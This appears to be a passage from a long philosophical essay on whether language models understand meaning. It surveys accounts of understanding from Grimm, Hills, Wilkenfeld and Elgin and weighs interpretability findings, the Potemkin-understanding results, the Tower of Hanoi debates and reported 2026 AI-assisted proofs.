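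The intentions don't have to be conscious or explicit. On this account, Sita has one internal representation for the animal and another for the sports equipment. She means the animal if the first representation leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the second premise is weaker. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever it means, so nothing inside the model could distinguish the two senses. That is true of the initial embedding, but in later layers attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe these representations as context-dependent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast Sita, who answers a question about the New York subway by recalling facts about places, with a model, which they say uses only correlations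 between tokens. But the experiment that swapped Texas features for California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku counts against this. An internal state that represents one place rather than another and leads to the corresponding answer looks much like an implicit intention as they define it.

They could reply that those features are also just lists of numbers, which we could interpret in endless ways. The same is true of the firing of Sita's nerve cells. If her concepts still have definite contents, it must be because of how they work or where they came from, so we have to ask whether a model's features are similar in those respects.

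Several philosophers deny that speakers need such intentions. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from a community that uses them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's point that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

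Another proposal is that a word's meaning lies in how people reason with it. On this view, anyone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", means *and* by the word. Language models follow these rules fairly reliably. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an AND circuit has the same structure, and an electrical panel might too, so the pattern means *and* only if A and B are already statements. The reflected Othello board raised the same problem, and here I think they are right that structure isn't enough.

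Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful because it preserves what the author meant. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output gets its meaning in a somewhat similar way, from the text it was trained on. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it could end up with exactly the same weights, so the meanings would have made no difference. One possible reply is that models with identical weights could still differ in what their outputs mean, just as two thermometers with identical insides can measure different rooms.

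The argument also leaves out other people's intentions. When a railway's computer assembles recorded words into an announcement that the 9.15 is late, passengers can call the announcement true or false even if nobody thought this. The railway meant its announcements to be in English, just as a chatbot's developers mean its answers to be, and this may be enough to give the answers a public meaning. But the announcement means nothing to the loudspeaker, so a public meaning doesn't show that the answers mean anything to the chatbot.

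Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots are useful because readers supply the meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about the subway, we can't help reading it. This explains why a chatbot's output seems meaningful, but not why it is so often true, since the ant's sentence would be true only by luck.

### Cameras, robots and training by results

Images help with the problem of Harnad's dictionary. Models that take in pictures can connect the word "bat" with the look of an animal or of a piece of sports equipment, and photographs of real games would show which square C5 is. *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* points out that such a model can name an apple in front of a phone and then suggest desserts. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Text may be enough if it has the right history, and a system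 that matches pictures with captions may have learned only which files go together, much as one classifier learned to recognize pictures of horses by their source tag.

None of this affects Searle's argument, because he would receive the pictures as more pages of numbers. Lerchner takes a similar position on robots. He concedes that a robot with sensors and limbs solves the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference, but he denies that it gains any experience. Sensors turn light or heat into voltages, hardware turns those into numbers, a program works on the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. He compares the robot to a weather model connected to live instruments, which is still not the weather. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about consciousness and still believe that a robot's internal states are about the objects around it.

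Training by results deals with the difficulty about raters. When a model learns to write software by running it, the reward depends on whether the program works. States that track what is in a file persist because they track it, and if the file has changed, they are wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. This gives models a fairly direct connection to files and programs, and it could give robots a similar connection to doors and cups. It does little to connect models to bats or the Golden Gate Bridge, which they still know about mainly through people's words and pictures. It also doesn't satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye unless the states it produces also explain what the model says in the way that Sita's concepts explain what she says.

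Bishop and Nasuto think that neither a robot body nor rewards can make the numbers mean anything to the system itself. A hungry animal has to eat or die, so food means something to it whether or not anyone interprets its behaviour. A robot gets its goals from its makers and has no stake in its own survival. Nasuto and colleagues once connected a culture of living rat neurons to a small robot, which sent the neurons signals about its surroundings and moved in response to theirs. They saw no sign of understanding, and Bishop and Nasuto take this to show that living tissue isn't enough without a whole organism that maintains itself. The experiment is weak evidence for that view, since almost any theory would predict little understanding in a dish of neurons that steers a robot.

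Their point about hunger is better. A low reward changes a network's parameters, but it doesn't endanger the machine that runs the network, and the next version doesn't suffer for the mistakes of the last. If numbers can mean something to a system only when the system can be better or worse off, present models probably don't qualify, even if their states refer to things. But an animal can have a lot at stake and understand very little, and a person who no longer had anything to gain or lose might still understand arithmetic.

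## What do philosophers mean by understanding?

Someone can understand the sentence "seven eights are fifty-six" without knowing that it is true, and can know that it is true without understanding arithmetic. Philosophers use "understanding" for several different achievements, and three of them matter for the argument about machines:

- understanding a sentence, or knowing what it means
- understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down
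- understanding a subject, such as arithmetic or the American Civil War

Understanding language differs from understanding why something is so. An electrician who reads no English may understand why a house burned down but not the fire report. Rumfitt's *Meaning and understanding* (1998) describes an influential school of philosophers who treat questions about meaning as questions about what speakers understand. The disputes over the Chinese room and grounding mostly concern understanding sentences. Since about 2000, philosophers who study knowledge have written much more about understanding why something is so and understanding a subject.

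### The child and the wiring

Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, quotes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner explains this to his young son. The boy believes his father, who is a reliable source, and the explanation is true. Pritchard says the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he can't imagine how wiring would start a fire.

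Suppose the fault was a loose connection behind a socket. A loose connection resists the current, and the heat it gives off each second is

heat = current² × resistance

A current of 10 amps through a resistance of 0.5 ohms produces 50 watts of heat, about as much as a soldering iron, in a spot the size of a fingertip. Someone who understands this can answer questions they haven't been told the answers to. If everything on that circuit had been switched off, no current would have flowed and the connection would have stayed cool. Half the current would have produced a quarter of the heat. An ordinary circuit breaker probably wouldn't have helped, because it cuts the power when the current is too high, and this current was normal. The boy can repeat "faulty wiring" correctly but can't answer any of these questions.

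Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, thinks Pritchard is too strict. If the boy realises that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands more. Most people know that chopping onions makes their eyes water but have never heard of the sulphur compounds responsible. If they had to know the chemistry to understand why they were crying, they might also have to know the physics beneath it, and hardly anyone would understand anything. If the boy doesn't realise that sound wires would have made a difference, Grimm doubts that he believes the explanation, since he may only be repeating it. Grimm seems right that understanding comes in degrees, but Pritchard's main point, that being able to state the cause is not enough, still holds.

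### What the boy lacks

Most philosophers who work on understanding agree that it involves connections, and Beckmann and Queloz start from the same idea when they discuss language models. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that people understand a subject when they grasp how pieces of information about it explain and support one another. A student who has memorised 500 dates from the Civil War doesn't understand the war until she sees, for example, how the Union's naval blockade weakened the South's economy. A conspiracy theory can be full of such connections, so Kvanvig also requires the central beliefs to be true.

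Grimm holds that the connections are in the world. Someone who grasps them sees how a change in one thing would change another, and so can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes his picture as a map that moves. In the case of the fire, arrows run from current and resistance to heat, and from heat to the wall. Someone who understands the map can change the current on it and work out what else changes. They also know that changing the socket's colour would make no difference.

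Alison Hills lists six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets them out in general terms, and for the fire they would be:

- following someone else's explanation of the fire
- explaining it in one's own words
- concluding from the loose connection that a fire was likely
- drawing the right conclusion about a similar fault, such as a worn plug
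- giving the right explanation when told about the fire
- giving the right explanation of a similar fire

Someone with a good memory could do several of these things from recall, but memory would not be enough for similar cases they had not seen before. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees.

Henk de Regt, who is mainly interested in scientific theories, says that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can see its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, they can see that heating a sealed can of gas raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into a formula will get the pressure right without meeting de Regt's condition.

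Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding why something happened means knowing the correct explanation, which requires no special mental power. Understanding improves as people learn more of the explanation, and as their reasons for accepting it get closer to those of a scientist who has compared it with its rivals. A fire investigator who has ruled out lightning, arson and a cigarette understands the fire better than a neighbour who guessed right. Khalifa would say that the boy needs more of this ordinary knowledge.

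Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, argues that understanding something requires a mental representation of it that the person can alter in useful ways. An electrician can picture the circuit, add a second heater to it in thought and see that the connection gets hotter. In *Understanding as Compression*, he later proposed that one person understands something better than another if the first can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised a logical proof for an exam and could not have continued if he had forgotten a step. An experienced logician remembers only the main idea and the rules, and rebuilds the rest.

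To measure compression, Wilkenfeld borrows a formula from statistics. The total length of a description is

L(H) + L(D given H)

where L(H) is the length of a general hypothesis and L(D given H) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data. Take the addition table modulo 113, which the small network described earlier learned. It has 12,769 entries, and each answer needs about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes some 87,000 bits. The instruction "add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" takes under 600 bits at 8 bits per character. It reproduces every entry, so there is nothing to add.

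But a file-compression program also finds short descriptions, and nobody thinks it understands the files. Wilkenfeld answers that the account concerns the kinds of compression that people can use in thought. This doesn't help much in judging machines, which may be able to use other kinds. A better answer is that a compressed file can only be used to recover the original, whereas the electrician can also use the short description to answer questions about unfamiliar circuits.

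### Wittgenstein's number series

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) against the view that understanding is something that happens in the mind at a particular moment, with correct answers only its effects. In his example, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and a second person watching suddenly says, "Now I can go on." The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or only thought "That's easy" and written 41.

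Wittgenstein denied that understanding a number series is a mental event, such as thinking of its formula. Someone could think of the formula without knowing how to use it, or continue the series correctly with nothing particular in mind. He advised readers not to think of understanding as a mental process, and to ask in what circumstances we say that a person can go on. We also say that people understand chess while they are asleep and not thinking about it.

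This is a strong argument against equating understanding with a feeling or a mental picture. It doesn't follow that we can ignore what happens inside a system, because correct answers can come from a copied list. Nor do a few correct answers show which rule someone is following. The formula

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

also gives 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29, but its next number is 161. Wittgenstein would not have looked for the right formula in the person's head, since a formula has to be applied, and people can apply it in different ways. With a machine, however, researchers can sometimes observe how it applies a rule as well as whether it contains one.

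### Is grasping more than an ability?

Nearly all these philosophers talk of "grasping" or "seeing" connections, but Hannon finds no agreement on what the words mean. Hills treats grasping as a set of abilities. Emily Sullivan objects that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, someone who knows that a traffic light is red would also have noticed if it had been green. Others think "grasping" is just another word for knowing.

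Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp thinks this being would understand everything, and concludes that understanding can't require manipulating representations. But a being that never draws inferences may still be able to, just as a pianist can play on days when she doesn't. If the being couldn't use anything it knew, it would be much less obvious that it understood.

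If grasping consists of abilities, the right questions can show whether a machine has it. But a machine could pass every such test and still lack grasping if it is a further state behind those abilities. Philosophers who believe in such a state need to say what it is. It could be an internal representation with the right connections, which researchers could look for, or it could be conscious experience.

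### Useful falsehoods

People may be able to understand a subject partly through false statements, even though nobody can know something false. In *Understanding and The Facts*, Elgin (2007) argues that strictly requiring understanding to be true fits neither science nor the way we use the word "understanding". One of Elgin's examples is a seven- or eight-year-old who believes that people descended from apes. Strictly, people and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child still understands evolution better than someone who thinks that humans didn't evolve. Similarly, Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors did, although he was wrong to think that the Earth moves in a circle.

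Kvanvig holds that someone can understand a subject despite false beliefs about minor matters, but not about central ones. Copernicus is a problem for this view, because the circle was central to his theory. Physicists also use the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. Defenders of the truth requirement reply that physicists don't believe this, but use it as a fiction to reach true conclusions about real gases. This is a good reply about gases but not about Copernicus, who believed that planetary motion was made up of circles. To credit him with understanding, they would have to say that he understood only what his theory got roughly right.

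Hannon suggests that falsehoods help only because human minds are limited. Elgin, in *Models in Scientific Understanding*, disagrees and thinks that even an all-knowing God would do well to use simplified models to understand the patterns in moving fluids. A God who could follow every molecule might miss what two gases have in common. But the true statement "the size of the molecules makes almost no difference here" would draw attention to the same pattern.

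In judging whether a machine understands something, it matters more whether it can identify where a falsehood stops being harmless than whether it ever uses one. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of carbon dioxide under ordinary room conditions to within 1 per cent. For 44 grams of the gas in a one-litre bottle at room temperature, the prediction is more than 10 per cent too high. A student who trusts the law equally in both cases understands gases less well than one who expects the error in the second.

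### Luck and degrees

In an example Hannon discusses, Winston lives in a state that falsifies history. He happens to pick the only accurate book from a room full of false ones, and learns from it that the Comanche dominated the southern plains because they were superior horsemen. Kvanvig, Pritchard and Hills think that Winston understands why the Comanche dominated, though many philosophers would deny that he knows why, since he could easily have picked another book. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can prevent both.

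In 2018 Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo tested what people say about such cases. Their participants read about Becky, who sees a chestnut explode as a blacksmith hits it. In one version, the hot anvil usually makes the chestnuts explode just before the hammer lands, but this time the hammer was the cause, so Becky's explanation that the hammer did it is right by luck. Some participants rated how well she knew why the chestnut exploded and others how well she understood it, and the ratings didn't differ significantly in this version or in any of the other three. This makes it harder to use luck to separate understanding from knowledge, though it can't show that ordinary judgements are correct.

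If luck does destroy understanding, nobody can tell whether a machine understands just by examining it. One network could understand while an identical one did not, because the first team checked its training texts and the second collected accurate ones by chance. That would be an odd result for understanding why something happens, since an electrician who happened to learn from the only good textbook in the library can still find a loose connection.

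Philosophers disagree much less about whether understanding comes in degrees. Wilkenfeld defines only what it is to understand something *better* than someone else, and lets the situation determine how much is enough to count as understanding it. A lecturer may say that a first-year student understands logic, while a committee choosing a professor may say that the same student doesn't. J. Adam Carter argues that a more demanding setting is a reason to credit the student with less understanding, rather than none. This avoids the odd result that the same student both understands logic and doesn't, but the degree still depends on the setting, even though the student hasn't changed. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, adds that accuracy and ability are separate scales. One person may have an accurate picture of a circuit but be slow to draw conclusions from it, while another reasons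 quickly from a picture that is partly wrong, and there may be no answer to which of them understands the circuit better.

### Does understanding require experience?

People often feel that they understand something when they don't. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people think they know how a helicopter gets its lift but are badly mistaken. De Regt concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for real understanding.

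In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the same news broadcast in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds but clearly have different experiences. This suggests that understanding a sentence can come with an experience of its own, but not that understanding requires it.

David Bourget argued more directly in 2017 that someone who has never seen red can reason about ripe tomatoes without fully grasping what they believe. If so, they lack an experience rather than an ability to reason. The argument is persuasive for colours and pain but weaker for wiring, because it is hard to say what experience an electrician who can answer every question about a circuit would still need. If all understanding requires consciousness, we can't yet tell whether a machine understands anything, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness.

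### Does it require commitment?

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later argued that people can be right or wrong about things only if they insist on certain standards. For example, a chess player who finds both her bishops on white squares early in a game concludes that somebody has moved a piece illegally or set up the board wrongly, because otherwise the game would no longer be chess. Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes "reckoning", or calculation, from "judgment". A system with judgment would know the difference between its own representations and the world, and would care about getting the world right. Smith thought the AI of the time could only reckon.

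One objection is that an electrician who doesn't care whether the house burns down can still understand the wiring. Haugeland could answer that even this electrician has to care whether the diagnosis is correct, or they would have no reason to check it. But a machine might check its answers thoroughly because training rewarded it for doing so. Haugeland and Smith would need to explain what caring adds to such checking.

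Robert Brandom, who used the example of a parrot that squawks "red" without having the concept, describes commitment in social terms. To assert something is to take responsibility for it. An investigator who reports that the wiring caused a fire allows others to rely on the claim and has to defend it if they challenge it. If records show that the power had been off for a week before the fire, the investigator must find another explanation or withdraw the report.

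A machine can give reasons and withdraw claims, and examiners can test whether it does so consistently. But examining the machine alone can't settle whether it is responsible for its claims, because that also depends on whether other people hold it to them. Responsibility seems to matter more for making assertions than for understanding. Someone who works out in private why a fuse keeps blowing understands the problem before making any claim to anyone.

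### Which conditions can we test?

The table applies the proposed conditions to a system that has to explain the house fire. "Outside" means examiners can test the condition with questions and tasks, and "inside" means they have to examine or alter the system's internal states.

| Condition | Where to look | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what would have happened otherwise (Grimm) | outside | ask whether a circuit breaker would have helped |
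| Explains the fire and handles similar cases (Hills) | outside | describe an unfamiliar fault in a plug |
| Sees general consequences without exact calculation (de Regt) | outside, and inside to rule out a hidden calculation | ask what happens to the heat if someone adds another heater |
| Compares rival explanations (Khalifa) | outside | supply evidence that favours lightning |
| Has the central facts right (Kvanvig) and knows where simplifications fail (Elgin) | outside | ask about a case that the simple formula gets wrong |
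| Gives reasons and withdraws refuted claims (Brandom) | outside | reveal that the power was off |
| Uses a representation that it can alter (Wilkenfeld) | inside | change the state that represents the current and see whether the predicted heat changes correctly |
| Works from a short description and not a long list (Wilkenfeld) | inside, with new cases as indirect evidence | find out which computation produces the answers |
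| Isn't right merely by luck (Grimm) | training records | check where the information came from |
| Has the relevant conscious experience (Bourget) | no agreed test | none |
| Cares about getting the world right (Haugeland, Smith) | no agreed test | careful checking is suggestive but has other explanations |
| Is responsible for what it says (Brandom) | the way people treat the system | none on the system alone |

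## Do today's networks understand anything?

A language model that correctly explains the house fire meets several of those conditions, but it may be repeating an explanation from its training data. Researchers have looked for better evidence inside the models and in problems that recall alone wouldn't solve.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a language model connects, and they propose a mechanism for each.

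| Kind | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different descriptions or pictures of one thing | a feature | the Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | things and the facts about them | weights that link features, or an internal state that the model keeps up to date | Michael Jordan and basketball; Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | many facts and the rule behind them | a circuit, meaning several parts of the network that together carry out a procedure | addition modulo 113 |

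A simpler circuit, the induction head, completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains "Michael" again. One attention head has marked "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later head finds the token with that mark and makes "Jordan" more probable as the next token. The same two steps work on random strings, which shows that training can produce a procedure that works whatever the words are. Beckmann and Queloz don't count this as principled understanding, because it connects no facts.

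The addition network was tiny and only did addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes two examples from general-purpose models. In the first, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. The prompt requested one more symptom to ask about. The model's answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it became active and led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis, a bile duct disorder.

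The second example is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta. In 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that it uses the same 28 units in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. The researchers had expected a separate method for each kind of question.

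### Which conditions does a circuit meet?

Beckmann and Queloz write that the modular addition circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". The circuit replaces thousands of memorised answers with a short procedure, as Wilkenfeld's account requires. It relies on facts about angles, and it gives the right answers to sums that were not in its training data.

The network does less well on other conditions. It can only output a number, so it can't follow or give an explanation, and on a generous reading it has two of Hills's six abilities. Grimm's condition requires knowing what would happen if things were different, but the network can't compute 55 + 71 modulo 114, because its input has no place for the modulus. A pocket calculator also has a compact, correct procedure that works for new sums, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and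 Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure, while engineers designed the calculator's. That is a good reason to say the network learned, but it doesn't show that the finished circuit understands more than the calculator does.

The diagnosis is better evidence. The model represented two explanations of the symptoms, favoured the one that fitted better, and changed its question appropriately when the researchers removed that explanation. That meets part of what Khalifa, Grimm and Wilkenfeld ask for, in one kind of case. A language model can also explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate rule for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A good explanation from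 a model is therefore weak evidence about how it does the task, though people are often wrong about their own mental processes too.

### Sound methods beside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of memorised passages, rules of thumb and general procedures, with little central control. When a model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" make every sport more likely, while his name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

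In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated general mechanisms from memorised material. They identified weights that matter a little for many inputs and weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second group stopped models from reproducing memorised passages and made them worse at answering factual questions from memory. It mostly preserved their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt.

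A crude mechanism can also override a sound one. Researchers have found a circuit in a language model that checks whether a conclusion follows from two premises, whatever the premises are about. Other parts of the model respond to whether the statements are plausible, and they can outweigh the circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

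Queloz and Beckmann therefore think it is a mistake to look for a model's understanding in a single place. They cite a 2026 study of GPT-2 in which twenty searches for a small set of connections sufficient for a task found several sets with little overlap. They compare a language model to a jury whose members, some expert and some careless, change every day and leave notes for their successors. They say such a system understands something only if it has a sound mechanism for the task that operates reliably when the task calls for it and controls the answer. On this view, the model with the logic circuit has a mechanism suited to understanding validity but doesn't reliably understand it.

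### Right definitions, wrong examples

If a model uses separate mechanisms to explain a concept and to apply it, it may define the concept correctly and still misuse it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

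"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" first explains why a short exam is a fair test of people. Let f*(x) be 1 if x is a correct use of a concept and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be the answer a particular person or model gives. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will misjudge many haiku in the same way. So there are small sets of questions, called keystones, that a person can answer correctly only if f = f* everywhere. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, they may pass the keystones while f differs from f* elsewhere. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

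The researchers used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how well they handled the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
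| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that guessing would score 1. In another test, each model judged examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, in about 1.5 per cent.

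These results show that a correct definition from those models was poor evidence that they could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, although they show examples of mistakes that they think no person with the concept would make. Their definition of understanding is also very strict, since a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, and experts disagree about borderline rhymes. Models also receive tokens rather than sounds, and someone deaf from birth may understand what rhyme is and still choose a word that doesn't rhyme. This doesn't explain the models' mistakes in game theory.

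The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from these error rates how often the models of late 2026 misuse concepts. Queloz and Beckmann expect such gaps in any model that uses different mechanisms to explain a concept and to apply it. Better training could make the gaps rarer without removing their cause.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The most widely discussed failures of 2025 involved puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had reasoning models write out every move. The models solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they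 also began to reason less, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics blamed the length of the answer. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it gets all L moves right with probability

P ≈ p^L

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. That works out to 99.3 per cent accuracy on each move. At the same accuracy, the model would solve 81 per cent of five-disk puzzles but only 3 per cent of nine-disk puzzles, the size at which Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed. A low, constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability as the puzzles get longer.

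*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks relabelled at random, so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if errors accumulate. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models did very well on 15 disks when they could write a program that prints the moves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program appears in many textbooks and the models may have memorised it.

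Shojaee and colleagues reply that the collapse remained when they turned off the random choice of tokens, and that models also failed on puzzles with short solutions. Their best evidence is River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river without leaving a forbidden combination of people together. Models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A model that fails 19 times in 20 on 11 moves is getting about a quarter of its moves wrong, so the length of the answer isn't the problem. But their larger River Crossing puzzles were a poor test, because six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models could handle more than 100 pairs once the puzzles had solutions, but still struggled with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic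 Frameworks* (2025) reports that models still collapsed when they made one move at a time and saw each result. Slips in a long list therefore explain much of the Hanoi result but probably not all of it.

By November 2025, a system built around a language model had solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how the system split the task into single moves and used repeated votes to catch errors. To have a 50 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake, a system must average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves. Much of that reliability came from the votes, so the result is stronger evidence of what the whole system can do than of what one model can do alone.

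Newer models still fail on large enough puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond some level of difficulty, and getting better at one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, who ran the study, assume a system that really reasoned would get worse gradually, while one that relied on rules of thumb would collapse. But the formula above, which also appears in their paper, predicts a steep fall for any system that makes occasional slips. As of December 2026, the leading models are about a year newer than the best ones in the study.

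### What a failure proves

These tests rely on the assumption that a system that understood the puzzle would not fail, so one that fails doesn't understand it. That assumption is often false for people. Utsho and colleagues explain one of their puzzles, measuring four litres with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug, by giving a sequence of steps that they say ends with four litres. The steps end with two litres in one jug and five in the other, one pour short of the solution. Nobody would conclude from this mistake that they don't understand the puzzle.

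The usual explanation for such slips is Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they do with it when tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone who knows how to multiply will still make mistakes with twenty-digit numbers. This explanation can excuse any failure unless it can be tested. One test is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the errors stop, as they do when the person gets pencil and paper. Another is to examine the network's internal workings. The circuit that checks arguments is competence in a fairly literal sense, and the plausibility mechanisms that outweigh it account for the poor performance. A model can also perform well without competence, as an image classifier does when it labels a picture "horse" because it detects a source tag rather than the animal.

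People and models sometimes fail in the same way. Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, much as the model does with apples. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law but still say that in a collision a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes on the lorry. Mancoridis and colleagues would answer that the students' mistake is consistent, so a teacher can find it with one good question and predict their other mistakes. A model that gives a bad rhyme and then rejects it has no consistent misconception of this kind.

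This difference is real and is a good reason not to rely on human exams when testing models. But it doesn't show that models understand nothing, unless anything that understands must make humanlike mistakes. Grimm's and Hills's conditions require reliability across similar cases, not a particular pattern of mistakes. A strange mistake therefore counts against a model's understanding of a concept if the model makes it often, for the same reason it would count against a person's.

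### New proofs

In 2026 language models also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude Fable 5, refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps whose outputs are polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The slopes of these outputs combine into a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which equals 1 at every point. The polynomial map (u, v) → (u − v², v) reverses the original map. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant has a polynomial inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the counterexample refutes this for three or more variables, while the two-variable case remains open. It adds that the counterexample was short enough for other mathematicians to check easily.

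The result of 26 October surprised computer scientists more. The 3-SAT problem is to decide, given a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each involving at most three of them, whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps any method needs grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some c greater than 1. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation ten days earlier without human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

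These proofs rule out the idea that models only repeat their training text. Researchers had treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption, so most of the training text about it would have treated it as true. Blind search doesn't explain the proofs either, because there are far too many possible strings of tokens to try. Something in the model has to distinguish promising steps from useless ones.

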